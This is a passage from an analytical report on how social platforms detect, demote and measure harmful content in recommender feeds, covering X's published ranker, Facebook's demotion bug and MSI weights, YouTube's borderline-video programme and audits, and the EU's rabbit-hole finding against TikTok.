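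Here n is the number of earlier posts by that author. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. The system also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so the second post from such an account keeps about 47% of its score even if no classifier has flagged it. Another step favours a varied selection over a run of similar posts.

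After the system selects 50 posts, a safety filter checks whether each one may be shown. Each check can let a post through, put it behind a warning or drop it. Only 35 posts reach the feed, so the other 15 can replace any that are dropped.

The checks are stricter for posts by people the viewer doesn't follow, and 26 of them apply only to those posts. One of the labels behind these extra checks comes from a spam detector tuned for high recall at the expense of precision. Wrongly hiding a post does the viewer little harm if they didn't ask for it, but hiding one by someone they chose to follow would be a more obvious mistake.

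In early December, Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X's code now looks up labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, if a post is labelled for pushing replies, its predicted replies no longer count towards its score. This is narrower than an ordinary demotion because it removes only the points the author was trying to gain. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is live because the final switch isn't in the public code.

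Between August and December, the penalty for "Not interested" fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Its weight went from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight of a like rose by a larger proportion, from 0.5 to 0.708.

### What the release leaves out

Roberg found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the May release didn't compile. The code referred to more than 60 settings, including the weight of a report, but the file containing them was missing. Outsiders could see that a predicted report counted against a post, but not how much. The August release added the missing weights.

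Outsiders still can't see much of what decides whether a post gets a label. X withheld the Grok systems that predict rule-breaking. From a comment in the code, onyxdigital learned that X also left out the prompts, which instruct the language model to detect spam replies. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, adds that X blanked out several severity thresholds and withheld the live ranker's trained parameters. X has therefore published much of how it adjusts the ranking, but far less of how it detects the problems that lead to those adjustments. Readers of the code can learn what a spam label does to a post, but not how often the label is wrong. They also can't confirm that X's servers run exactly the code it has published.

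X's new tool, Under the Hood, gives some authors a little more information. A web developer downloaded one account's report for Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026). Of the account's 383 posts in July, two had received the high-recall spam label, which hid them from recommendations to non-followers. The report didn't identify the two posts, so the developer couldn't check whether the label was right.

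The tool may also miss some demotions. When the system classifies a reply as spam, it normally labels the reply and sets its ranking score to zero. According to onyxdigital, the code skips the label for government accounts and some highly ranked ones but can still set the score to zero. An author who checked only for labels would miss these demotions. It isn't publicly known how often this happens.

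### Why a rule is easier to change than a ranker

Rules applied when the feed is served are quick to add and undo. For example, X added a filter to handle Brazil's electoral law during the country's 2026 elections. It could do this without retraining the ranker, and it can remove the filter when it no longer needs it. If a demotion hits too many harmless posts, staff can raise the threshold or weaken the multiplier. Retraining takes longer because the new model needs suitable labels and fresh tests. The new model may also behave differently on posts unrelated to the problem.

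The drawback is that the rule doesn't change the ranker. The ranker still gives A a score of 0.40, and the rule has to correct it every time. Suppose 1% of candidate posts are harmful, but they attract so much engagement that the ranker would give them 3% of views. A filter with 80% recall removes most of the harmful posts. The table compares this filter with a ranker trained not to favour harmful posts.

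| Share of views that go to harmful posts | Filter works | Filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker favours harmful posts | about 0.6% | 3% |
| Ranker doesn't favour them | about 0.2% | 1% |

With the first ranker, the harmful posts that the filter misses still get about three times their share of views. The platform also relies more on the filter, because there is more harmful content for it to hold back.

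A filter may also leave the ranker favouring posts just below the threshold. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that wherever Facebook drew the line, the closer a post came to it, the more people engaged with the post, even when they said afterwards that they didn't like it. Removing everything above the line doesn't change this, but a demotion that grows stronger as posts approach the line can counteract it if the classifier can tell how close they are.

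Some faults lie in what the ranker favours overall rather than in individual posts. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X's ranker favours populist and right-wing posts because it has learned that anger holds people's attention. This preference would be in the trained parameters, without programmers having to write it into the code, so the code alone can't show whether the argument is right. If it is right, a filter would be a poor remedy, because many of the posts would break no rule. X would have to change what the ranker learns to predict or how much weight the formula gives each response.

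### How Facebook's demotions failed

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims. Instead, views of these posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report that The Verge obtained. Demotions of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media also didn't work properly. The engineers couldn't find the cause, and the surge faded after a few weeks but returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

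The bug had been in the software since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until that October, about two years later. The engineers then took about five months to find and fix it. The public learned of it only when The Verge published its article at the end of March.

A broken demotion is easy to overlook. The feed still loads, and the posts in it are allowed on the platform. Users can't complain that a post is too high if they don't know where it should have been. Engagement may rise, because demoted posts are often engaging. At Facebook, some other protections, including deletions and fact-checkers' labels, also kept working while demotion was broken.

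It is unclear how much harm the fault did. The internal report said that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks". In The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), a Meta spokesman replied that the bug had affected "only a very small number of views", because most posts aren't eligible for demotion. Both statements may be true, since the first could refer to all views for which demotions were unreliable and the second only to views of posts that should have ranked lower.

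Meta also said that the increases in its internal metrics were small and temporary. But such a failure can be hard to see in a total. If posts due for demotion normally get 1% of all views, a 30% increase brings them to only 1.3%. A company can test the rule more directly by recording each flagged post's score before and after the demotion step. If a post's score is 0.40 both times, the rule isn't working.

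## Testing whether a repair worked

Comparing scores before and after a demotion shows only that the rule is running. A company needs larger and slower tests to find out whether people see less of the harmful content and whether they are better off.

### From past data to launch

According to Stray and colleagues, engineers usually begin with an offline test, in which they run the changed system on past data. For example, they might rerank last month's candidate posts with a new penalty and count how many harmful posts leave the top places. The test takes little effort, and a faulty version can't hurt anyone. But the data contain reactions only to posts that the old system showed, so offline tests are better for discarding bad versions than for proving that a good one works.

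Versions that pass go into an A/B test with a small group of users. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a later difference between them comes from either the change or chance. Chance matters a lot when the harm is rare. Suppose 1% of views are harmful and a change cuts them by 10%. If people label 10,000 views from each group, they should find about 100 harmful ones in the comparison group and 90 in the other. But chance typically shifts the gap between the counts by about 14, so a gap of 10 would be weak evidence that the change worked. With a million views per group, the expected gap is 1,000 and the typical shift is about 140. Paying people to label that many views is expensive, so a team may want a classifier to count the harmful ones instead.

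Staff then review the results and decide whether to launch. A repair may lower engagement, worsen another safety metric or harm creators, so teams have to negotiate over whether the gain justifies it. The choice of metrics can determine the decision in advance. YouTube later reported that views fell by 20% immediately after it added watch time to its recommender in 2012. The company kept the change because it considered watch time a better sign of value, but a strict guardrail on views would have blocked it.

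Outsiders rarely see these reviews, but US lawsuits have made some internal documents public. In *Measuring Risk 2* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, compares such documents from YouTube and Snap with the risk assessments the companies file in the EU.

Companies usually release an approved change gradually so that staff can stop if something breaks. They may also keep a small group of users on the old system for months, which is called a holdback test. This can reveal effects that grow or fade after the A/B test ends. However, people in the holdback group keep seeing the content the repair was meant to reduce. That may be acceptable for misleading headlines, but it is hard to justify for videos that encourage self-harm.

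Guardrail metrics protect the repair from later launches, though a series of small losses can still undo it. Suppose a repair lowers prevalence from 1% to 0.52%, and the guardrail lets each later launch raise it by up to 1% of its current value. Fifty launches could raise it to 0.86% without breaking the rule. A fixed ceiling on prevalence would prevent this. Having too many guardrails makes false alarms likely. If a company checks 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one.

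### What A/B tests miss

An A/B test that divides users into groups can't predict how creators will respond to a repair, because both groups watch the same creators. Suppose a test on 1% of users halves the recommended views that a clickbait channel gets from them. The channel loses about 0.5% of its recommended views overall, and its owner probably doesn't notice. After launch, the channel loses half, and its owner may write more honest headlines, find wording that the classifier misses, or give up. The company could instead demote a random half of such channels and compare them with the rest, but the rest would pick up some of the lost viewers, so the comparison would exaggerate the effect.

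Effects on society also spread between groups. If people in the test group no longer see a rumour, they can't pass it on to friends in the comparison group. Both groups then see less of it, so the difference between them understates the benefit. People who don't use the platform, such as the targets of a hateful video, aren't in either group.

Attitudes and habits may take years to change, and few tests run that long. A holdback group, which keeps the old ranking, becomes less useful over time because creators adapt to the new one. After a year or two, its members see the old ranking applied to videos made for the new one, which isn't what they would have seen without the repair.

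### Measuring a repair with its own classifier

A company that uses the same classifier to demote harmful posts and to count them will overestimate its success. Suppose harmful posts get 1.0% of all views, and the ones the classifier recognises get 0.6%. The company cuts views of the recognised posts by 80%, and those views go to harmless posts instead. The classifier's count of harmful views falls by 80%, but the true number falls by only 48%, from 1.0% to 0.52% of all views.

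| Share of all views | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts the classifier recognises | 0.60% | 0.12% | 80% |
| Harmful posts it misses | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0% |
| All harmful posts | 1.00% | 0.52% | 48% |

A dashboard that relies on the classifier shows a fall of 80%, while the true fall is 48%. The error can grow as authors adapt. Suppose they reword a quarter of the recognised posts, measured by views, so that the classifier misses them. Recognised posts would then get 0.45% of views without the demotion and 0.09% with it, while missed posts would get 0.55%. The dashboard would now show a fall of 85%, but the true fall would shrink to 36%.

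The remedy is to draw a random sample of views and have people label the posts. The raters shouldn't know what score the classifier gave a post or whether the view came from the test group. The sample has to be large. In the original example, 10,000 labelled views from each group would probably put the fall between 27% and 63%, which is enough to reject the dashboard's 80%. With 100,000 views from each group, the range narrows to between about 42% and 53%. At the 65 cents a video that Zefr paid its reviewers, the smaller test would cost $13,000 and the larger one $130,000.

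Pinterest's method of oversampling suspicious posts saves less money after a repair, because 77% of the remaining harmful views go to posts the classifier misses. If the company uses that classifier's scores to choose the sample, the sample will include few of these posts. The estimate is still correct on average, but it depends on a handful of posts with very large weights. Labels from a language model are cheaper, but they are a poor check if the same model labelled the classifier's training data, since the model may repeat the mistakes it made there.

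According to Google's EU risk assessment (2025), YouTube estimates how often people watch videos that break its rules by having reviewers judge a random sample of videos. This "violative view rate" is around 0.1% of views. The sample also shows staff what kinds of videos their detection systems miss. YouTube tests its survey model in a similar way, by leaving some answers out of the training data and comparing the model's predictions with them.

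### YouTube's programme on borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about historic events like 9/11. The company expected the change to apply to less than 1% of YouTube's content and began with a very small set of videos in the United States. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

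Evaluators from outside the company judge the videos, using public guidelines. To decide whether a video is borderline, they consider several factors, including whether it is:

- inaccurate, misleading or deceptive
- insensitive or intolerant
- harmful or potentially harmful

YouTube combines the evaluators' assessments into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation. The evaluators also assess how authoritative a video is by considering whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise it requires, how reputable the speaker and channel are, what its main topic is, and whether it is satire. On news and information topics, YouTube promotes videos that score higher for authority.

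In December 2019, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* said that each video gets up to nine opinions from evaluators, and that some subjects require certified experts, such as doctors for claims about medical treatments. YouTube trains models on the evaluators' consensus, which help review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The recommender then demotes any video classified as borderline.

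By that December, YouTube had made more than 30 changes to reduce recommendations of such videos. It reported that the time US viewers spent watching them through recommendations of channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70% between January, when the programme began, and the four weeks from 17 September to 14 October 2019. Each change could have had a small effect, since 30 changes that each removed 4% of the remaining watch time would together reduce it by about 71%.

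The 70% fall covers only watch time from non-subscribed recommendations. If these accounted for half of borderline watch time in January, the total would have fallen by 35%, assuming that nobody found the videos another way. The figure also compares two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so changes in the news or in uploads could have affected it. YouTube did not explain in the announcement how it decided which watched videos were borderline. If it used the classifier that drives the demotions, the true fall was probably smaller.

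### An outside audit of the programme

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, tested YouTube's claim without access to its data. They chose just over 1,000 popular news and information channels. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each channel and collected the first 20 videos YouTube recommended to watch next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, which gave them more than 8 million recommendations to analyse.

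The researchers then built their own classifier for conspiracy videos, training it on about 1,100 examples. It used each video's title, description, tags, transcript and top comments, and the comments had the most influence. On 340 new videos that a person had labelled, its precision was 78% and its recall 86%. Those videos were spread evenly across the range of scores, but most recommended videos are ordinary ones with low scores, so recall on real recommendations may have been lower. The researchers corrected for false alarms by counting a video with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a conspiracy video. They didn't correct for videos the classifier missed, so their estimates of how common conspiracy videos were are probably too low.

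Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of the recommendations at the end of 2018, shortly before YouTube's announcement. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019, reached a low of 3% in early June, and then rose again. Faddoul and colleagues found this mostly consistent with the reductions YouTube reported. But YouTube's starting point was close to a peak, so some of the fall might have happened without the programme.

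The researchers also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside, because a recommendation next to a popular video reaches far more people. The improvement was smaller by this measure, with conspiracy recommendations 40% less common at the end of the audit than when YouTube announced the programme. This may be the fairer figure to compare with YouTube's 70%, because watch time also depends on how many people see a recommendation.

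The change was uneven across channels. Ten channels that together had accounted for more than 20% of conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 fell to less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, together rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the five mixed legitimate videos with conspiracy theories. Faddoul and colleagues concluded that YouTube was selecting mainly by channel, which would explain why a conspiracy video on a trusted channel could still be recommended.

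Results also varied by topic. The audit found few recommendations of videos about the three subjects YouTube had named in its announcement, and none that promoted conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. But YouTube continued to recommend videos about supposed secrets of ancient history and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about the US government. The researchers inferred that YouTube could suppress a topic when it chose to, and that the remaining recommendations were due more to its policy than to the limits of its technology.

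The study could not determine why the recommendations rebounded. Creators may have learned to get around the system, YouTube may have replaced manual checks with automatic ones, or it may have relaxed its criteria.

The audit doesn't directly contradict the 70% figure. It counted recommendations of conspiracy videos, while YouTube measured watch time for "borderline" videos, a different category. The audit also continued for four months after YouTube's measurements ended. It used no login or cookies, so it couldn't show what YouTube recommended to people with a history of watching conspiracy videos, who may have seen many more of them. Its main strength is that its classifier had no part in the demotions, so it could count videos that YouTube's system missed.

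### YouTube's policy since the audit

YouTube still has a policy of limiting borderline recommendations. An undated YouTube policy page says the programme has covered every market since March 2021 and aims to keep views of non-subscribed, recommended borderline videos below 0.5%. YouTube cites the 70% fall from 2019 as evidence, but gives no current figure to compare with the goal. In *Does YouTube's Algorithm Reward Risky Prank Content?*, Moses (2026), a former member of the company's trust and safety team, also lists reducing borderline material among YouTube's principles.

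However, the emphasis of Google's EU risk assessment shifted in 2025. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared it with the previous year's and found that Google had replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information", and "authoritative sources" with "high-quality sources". Google also highlighted its policies on misleading information that poses a "serious risk of egregious harm", which Bernard reads as a step back from enforcement in less severe cases. The new wording doesn't prove that the recommender has changed, and Bernard notes that companies may leave things out of a report just to shorten it.

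YouTube has also relaxed some of its removal rules. Since December 2024, a video that YouTube considers in the public interest may stay up even if as much as half of it breaks the rules. The limit used to be a quarter, according to Observador's *Youtube enfraquece moderação de conteúdos devido a "interesse público"* (2025), which cites The New York Times. Such changes make success harder to measure, because if reviewers no longer count these videos as violations, the violative view rate could fall while people watch the same videos.

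YouTube limits repeated recommendations to teenagers of videos that may be harmless once but harmful in quantity, such as those that idealise certain body types. In March 2025 it extended these limits to more topics, including bad financial advice and videos that portray teenagers as cruel.

An outside test suggests that YouTube's recommendations to teenagers have improved but that serious failures remain. Infostart's *Hiába ígérték az ellenkezőjét, még mindig egészségtelen videókat ajánl a YouTube* (2026) reports that CCDH posed as a 13-year-old girl searching for videos about body image and unsafe diets. About a tenth of the videos YouTube recommended promoted extreme calorie restriction or harmful substances, compared with a quarter in the same test in 2024. One recommended living on 170 calories a day. Google said it had removed the videos named in the study. The test can't show what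 caused the improvement, because a British law requiring platforms to protect children from such content also took effect in 2025. It also can't show what a typical teenager sees, because the fictional girl searched for these topics.

Reporting a video may not help much either. In October 2026, Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* described how two fact-checking organisations reported more than 300 French and Spanish videos to the platforms. YouTube never answered. This tested how the platforms handle reports, so it doesn't show whether YouTube had already demoted the videos.

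### Measuring attitudes as well as views

Even an accurate count of views of harmful content can't show whether a repair changes how people think or feel. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which studied hostility towards people who support another political party. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had found that switching people to a chronological feed didn't measurably affect polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change, moving only the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility.

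*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint, describes a study run on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model on the server identified political posts and checked each one for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. In an earlier study, the model's labels had matched those of trained annotators about as closely as the annotators' labels matched one another.

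The researchers ran two experiments side by side in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a comparison group with an unchanged ranking. After three days without changes, the reranking ran for seven days. 1,256 people finished, 727 in the first experiment and 529 in the second.

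Hostile posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds at the start. In the first experiment, exposure to them fell by 91.2% relative to the comparison group, and in the second it rose by 23.1%. These figures rely on the same language model that reranked the posts, so they have the same weakness as a company's dashboard. But the main outcome came from the participants, who rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

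| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in warmth the day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Change in warmth while using the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Change in anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Change in sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All changes are relative to the comparison group, and anger and sadness were also measured on a 100-point scale. The effects on warmth are small, and their confidence intervals the day after the experiment almost reach zero, so the true effects could be close to nothing or nearly twice as large. The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which is reassuring. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that a change of about two points equals roughly three years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United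 States. This comparison helps to convey the size of the change, but it doesn't show that a week of reranking would have a permanent effect, because the researchers didn't test whether the warmth lasted. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant the day after the experiment.

Participants probably didn't just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, a co-author, told Northeastern University that the team removed no posts because of concerns about censorship.

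The sample limits how far the results apply. All participants were American Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. About two-thirds were Democrats. The researchers found no significant difference between the parties, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest one.

The effect on engagement is also uncertain. None of the differences in visits, reposts or likes were statistically significant, and the researchers suggest that any effect would be small. But people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their comparison group, about 16% less. Those who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in theirs. These gaps may be due to chance, but the experiment was far too small to rule out changes of less than 1%, which companies take into account when deciding whether to launch.

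Like an A/B test, the experiment also couldn't measure how authors would adapt to a new ranking. So few people had the extension that politicians and commentators on X had no reason to change how they wrote. If X demoted such posts for everyone, some authors might become less hostile, while others might learn to express the same hostility in ways that the language model doesn't detect.

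## Harms that the cycle misses or creates

A repair can pass its tests and still leave people worse off. The cycle targets kinds of items that someone has already identified, so it can miss harm that no single item causes. The new ranking may also create new problems, and creators may respond to the ranking in ways that undo the benefit. Many repairs also come long after the harm has spread.

### Harm that comes from repetition

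The classifiers described so far score one item at a time. A video about losing weight may correctly get a low probability of harm, since most people can watch it without being harmed. Someone who sees forty such videos in an evening may be worse off, but the classifier gives the fortieth the same q as the first.

Prevalence also doesn't show whether exposure is spread evenly or concentrated among a few people. Suppose 10,000 people each watch 100 videos a day, and 3% of all views go to diet videos. Prevalence is 3% whether everyone sees three of them a day or 300 people see nothing else and the rest see none. In Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram, "eating disorder adjacent" content averaged about 4.7% of what each teenager saw. Teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw more of it than their peers, which the average doesn't show. They also saw more content about risky behaviour,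 cruelty, suffering and other mature themes. This content and the body-related posts together made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for their peers, according to the Deccan Chronicle.

In 2021, a newspaper set up an automated TikTok account that behaved like a depressed user. After 36 minutes, 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression, according to Tom's Guide's *TikTok just made a huge change to its For You feed*. That same year, TikTok acknowledged in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* that some content may be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". It already avoided showing two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound, and it was testing ways to avoid a series of videos on themes such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups.

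### The European Commission's finding on TikTok

Nearly five years later, on 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or sufficiently reduced the risk of "rabbit holes" in its For You feed. A rabbit hole can form when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss. The system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more of them, which gives the person more chances to watch. According to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), the Commission believes that this can increase sadness and anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders.

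The European Commission's investigators deliberately studied TikTok videos that an ordinary harm classifier would let through. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that they chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials gave the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends as examples, and said that such videos could look harmless in isolation but did damage through repetition. The Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) had similarly reported that TikTok drew accounts posing as French teenagers into depressive content after they showed an interest in sadness or mental health struggles.

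TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models to mix other topics into the feed, but the Commission considers that people still see similar videos too often. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "Not interested" button stops working after a while. The sock-puppet tests by Kaplan and colleagues partly support this, because the topic sometimes came back once accounts started watching it again.

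The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would probably weaken the loop, because people may linger on a distressing video without wanting another. But it wouldn't end the loop, because interactions such as likes can also shape the feed. *AutoLike* describes how automated accounts could use them to steer TikTok's feed towards chosen topics and moods, and someone preoccupied with their weight may sincerely like diet videos.

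Controls also help only the people who use them. TikTok users in the EU can already choose a feed that isn't personalised, but only 0.2% do, according to an official cited in Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*.

TikTok rejects the findings. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, it said the Commission's claims "distort our platform's architecture" and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The findings aren't final. Outsiders can't easily check either account, because the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and TikTok hasn't disclosed how much repetition it allows.

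TikTok's published evidence also doesn't establish whether dispersion works. In its 2025 risk assessment for the EU, the company rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok based this rating partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't measure its effect.

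An internal TikTok review from 2023 shows a case in which a classifier for rule violations would have changed little. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the document, which is under court seal. TikTok examined the 7,563 videos that a 16-year-old American saw in the two weeks before he died by suicide in February 2022. Of these, 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rule, and almost 10% broke the rules. Even if a perfect classifier had removed every violation and nothing had replaced them, about 81% of the remaining videos would have had those themes.

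TikTok had by then begun to introduce a protection against such repetition, but it withheld the protection from about 10% of US users, including the teenager, to measure the effect on engagement. His case illustrates the danger of holdback tests, though Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* cautions that the review doesn't establish that TikTok caused his death. The review also can't show how much the protection would have helped him. Afterwards, TikTok's reviewers recommended a much smaller comparison group and shorter tests.

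### Could a classifier judge the whole sequence?

Staff can put repetition through the same repair cycle as any other problem if they define it for a sequence of items. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou does this in its online shop. In one session, the shop showed someone five very similar pairs of trousers in positions 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The existing rule compared only items within a window of two, so it didn't apply when other products appeared between the trousers. A language model that processed the whole session detected the pattern, and a second model proposed a stricter limit on such trousers across a session.

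In a sample of 500 cases, manual inspection identified 36 bad ones. The language model flagged 142, and human reviewers confirmed 95% of them. Detecting repetition is therefore practical on a large platform, at least for shopping.

Limiting how often a user sees one kind of video is harder when the ranker keeps learning. Suppose a diet video scores 0.40 for a user, the best alternative scores 0.30, and a rule subtracts 0.04 for each diet video among the last 20 she saw. With two diet videos in that window, the next one scores 0.32 and still ranks first. With three, it scores 0.28 and ranks below the alternative, so diet videos level off at three in 20, or 15%. But if she watches them to the end, the ranker may raise their score. If the score before the subtraction rises to 0.60, the same rule allows eight in 20, or 40%. TikTok hasn't published enough to show whether its dispersion models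 fail in this way.

The teenager in TikTok's review saw about 540 videos a day. A fixed cap of three in 20 would apply no matter how interested she seemed, but it would still allow up to 81 of the restricted videos a day. A recommender may therefore need to cap the total number of these videos as well as their share.

Either cap depends on recognising which videos are similar. Kuaishou's shop once showed three nearly identical massage tools in one list because its catalogue filed them under massage hammers, manual massagers and fitness equipment. Sad videos are harder to group, since one may be about a breakup, another about loneliness, and a third may just show a quotation over music. A cap that relied on Meta's tools for finding rule violations would have counted almost none of the content that worried the company's researchers.

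The labels are also harder to produce. A rater would have to look through dozens of videos, and the right answer may depend on the viewer. Ten videos about depression could deepen one person's despair and help another feel less alone. Counting videos by topic avoids this judgement but treats both people the same. Telling them apart would mean inferring something about their mental health, which raises a privacy problem.

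Kuaishou also had an easier commercial decision, because people rarely want five similar pairs of trousers, and orders rose by 0.71% in the A/B test. A teenager may keep watching the fortieth sad video, so breaking up that sequence could reduce viewing time. Sequence classifiers could solve much of the detection problem, but a company would still have to accept a possible loss of engagement.

### When one repair causes the next problem

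Stray and colleagues were particularly concerned about repairs that replace one problem with another that is harder to measure. For example, a company that optimises for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 as an improvement on views, but the Commission now objects to a similar signal on a different platform and wants TikTok to stop using viewing time altogether.

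Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is the best-documented case. The company began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially between friends and family. Stray and colleagues describe MSI as an explicit proxy for well-being, and noted in 2021 that Facebook had published nothing about whether people were better off.

The new formula gave points for different responses to a post. Most of the values below come from *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, and the original value of the emoji reactions comes from Nieman Lab (2021).

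| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5, later reduced to between 0 and 2 |
| Reshare | 5 |
| Text comment | 15 to 30 |

Facebook's formula could give a post a high score because strangers were arguing about it, since a comment that started a quarrel could earn as many points as one that congratulated a friend. In 2018, a BuzzFeed list about things that white people say received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that many of the comments came from people who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. By the weights in the table, the shares would be worth 65,000 points and the comments at least 240,000. These totals are rough because Facebook's real formula had other terms and ignored comments of a single character.

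Facebook's researchers later found signs that the change had backfired. In internal memos, they warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, according to the News Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers. An outside report from 2019, described by Nieman Lab, found that the change had favoured articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages.

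This evidence does not isolate the effect of the new weights. The memos were leaked, so they may not be typical of Facebook's research, and American politics was divisive in those years for many other reasons. A Facebook spokesman said that divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Even so, the formula clearly favored posts that provoked many comments, regardless of the comments' content.

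Facebook revised the weights, and by September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, depending on the emoji. A spokesman quoted by Canal Meio said that the company's goal remained the same and that the formula was "continually updated and refined". The lower reaction weights may have had a limited effect on posts that started arguments. At the 2018 weights, a post with 100 angry reactions and 100 comments gets 500 points from the reactions and at least 1,500 from the comments. If comments keep their value, reducing the reactions to zero removes at most a quarter of the total.

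Guardrail metrics are the usual protection against such side effects. If Facebook had tracked how often people saw hostile arguments and refused to launch any change that raised that number, it might have noticed the problem before the change reached everyone. But a guardrail can only protect against a harm that staff have thought of and know how to measure.

According to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*, a Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts, including those that make people angry, could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. A company can turn such a warning into a metric before launch, while the harm is still a guess. It can also watch broader measures, such as whether people feel their time was well spent, which may fall even when nobody has predicted why.

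### How creators adapt to a measure

Goodhart's law applies to recommenders because a measure is only correlated with what it stands for. People who want a high score will look for the easiest way to get one, even if that breaks the correlation.

Suppose that 100 posts on a site attract long discussions, of which 80 are conversations people value and 20 are quarrels. A long discussion then correctly indicates a valued conversation 80% of the time, and the site begins to give such posts more reach. Publishers notice and write another 180 posts designed to start quarrels. Now 280 posts attract long discussions, but still only 80 are conversations people value. The signal is therefore correct only 29% of the time, although neither the formula nor the readers have changed.

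Something like this seems to have happened after Facebook's change. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained that the posts that went viral were "fad/junky science", gross pictures and "extremely disturbing news", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience, and Peretti said that staff felt "pressure to make bad content". In a 2019 internal report, Facebook's researchers wrote that political parties in Europe, Taiwan and India had said the change forced them to be more negative in their posts.

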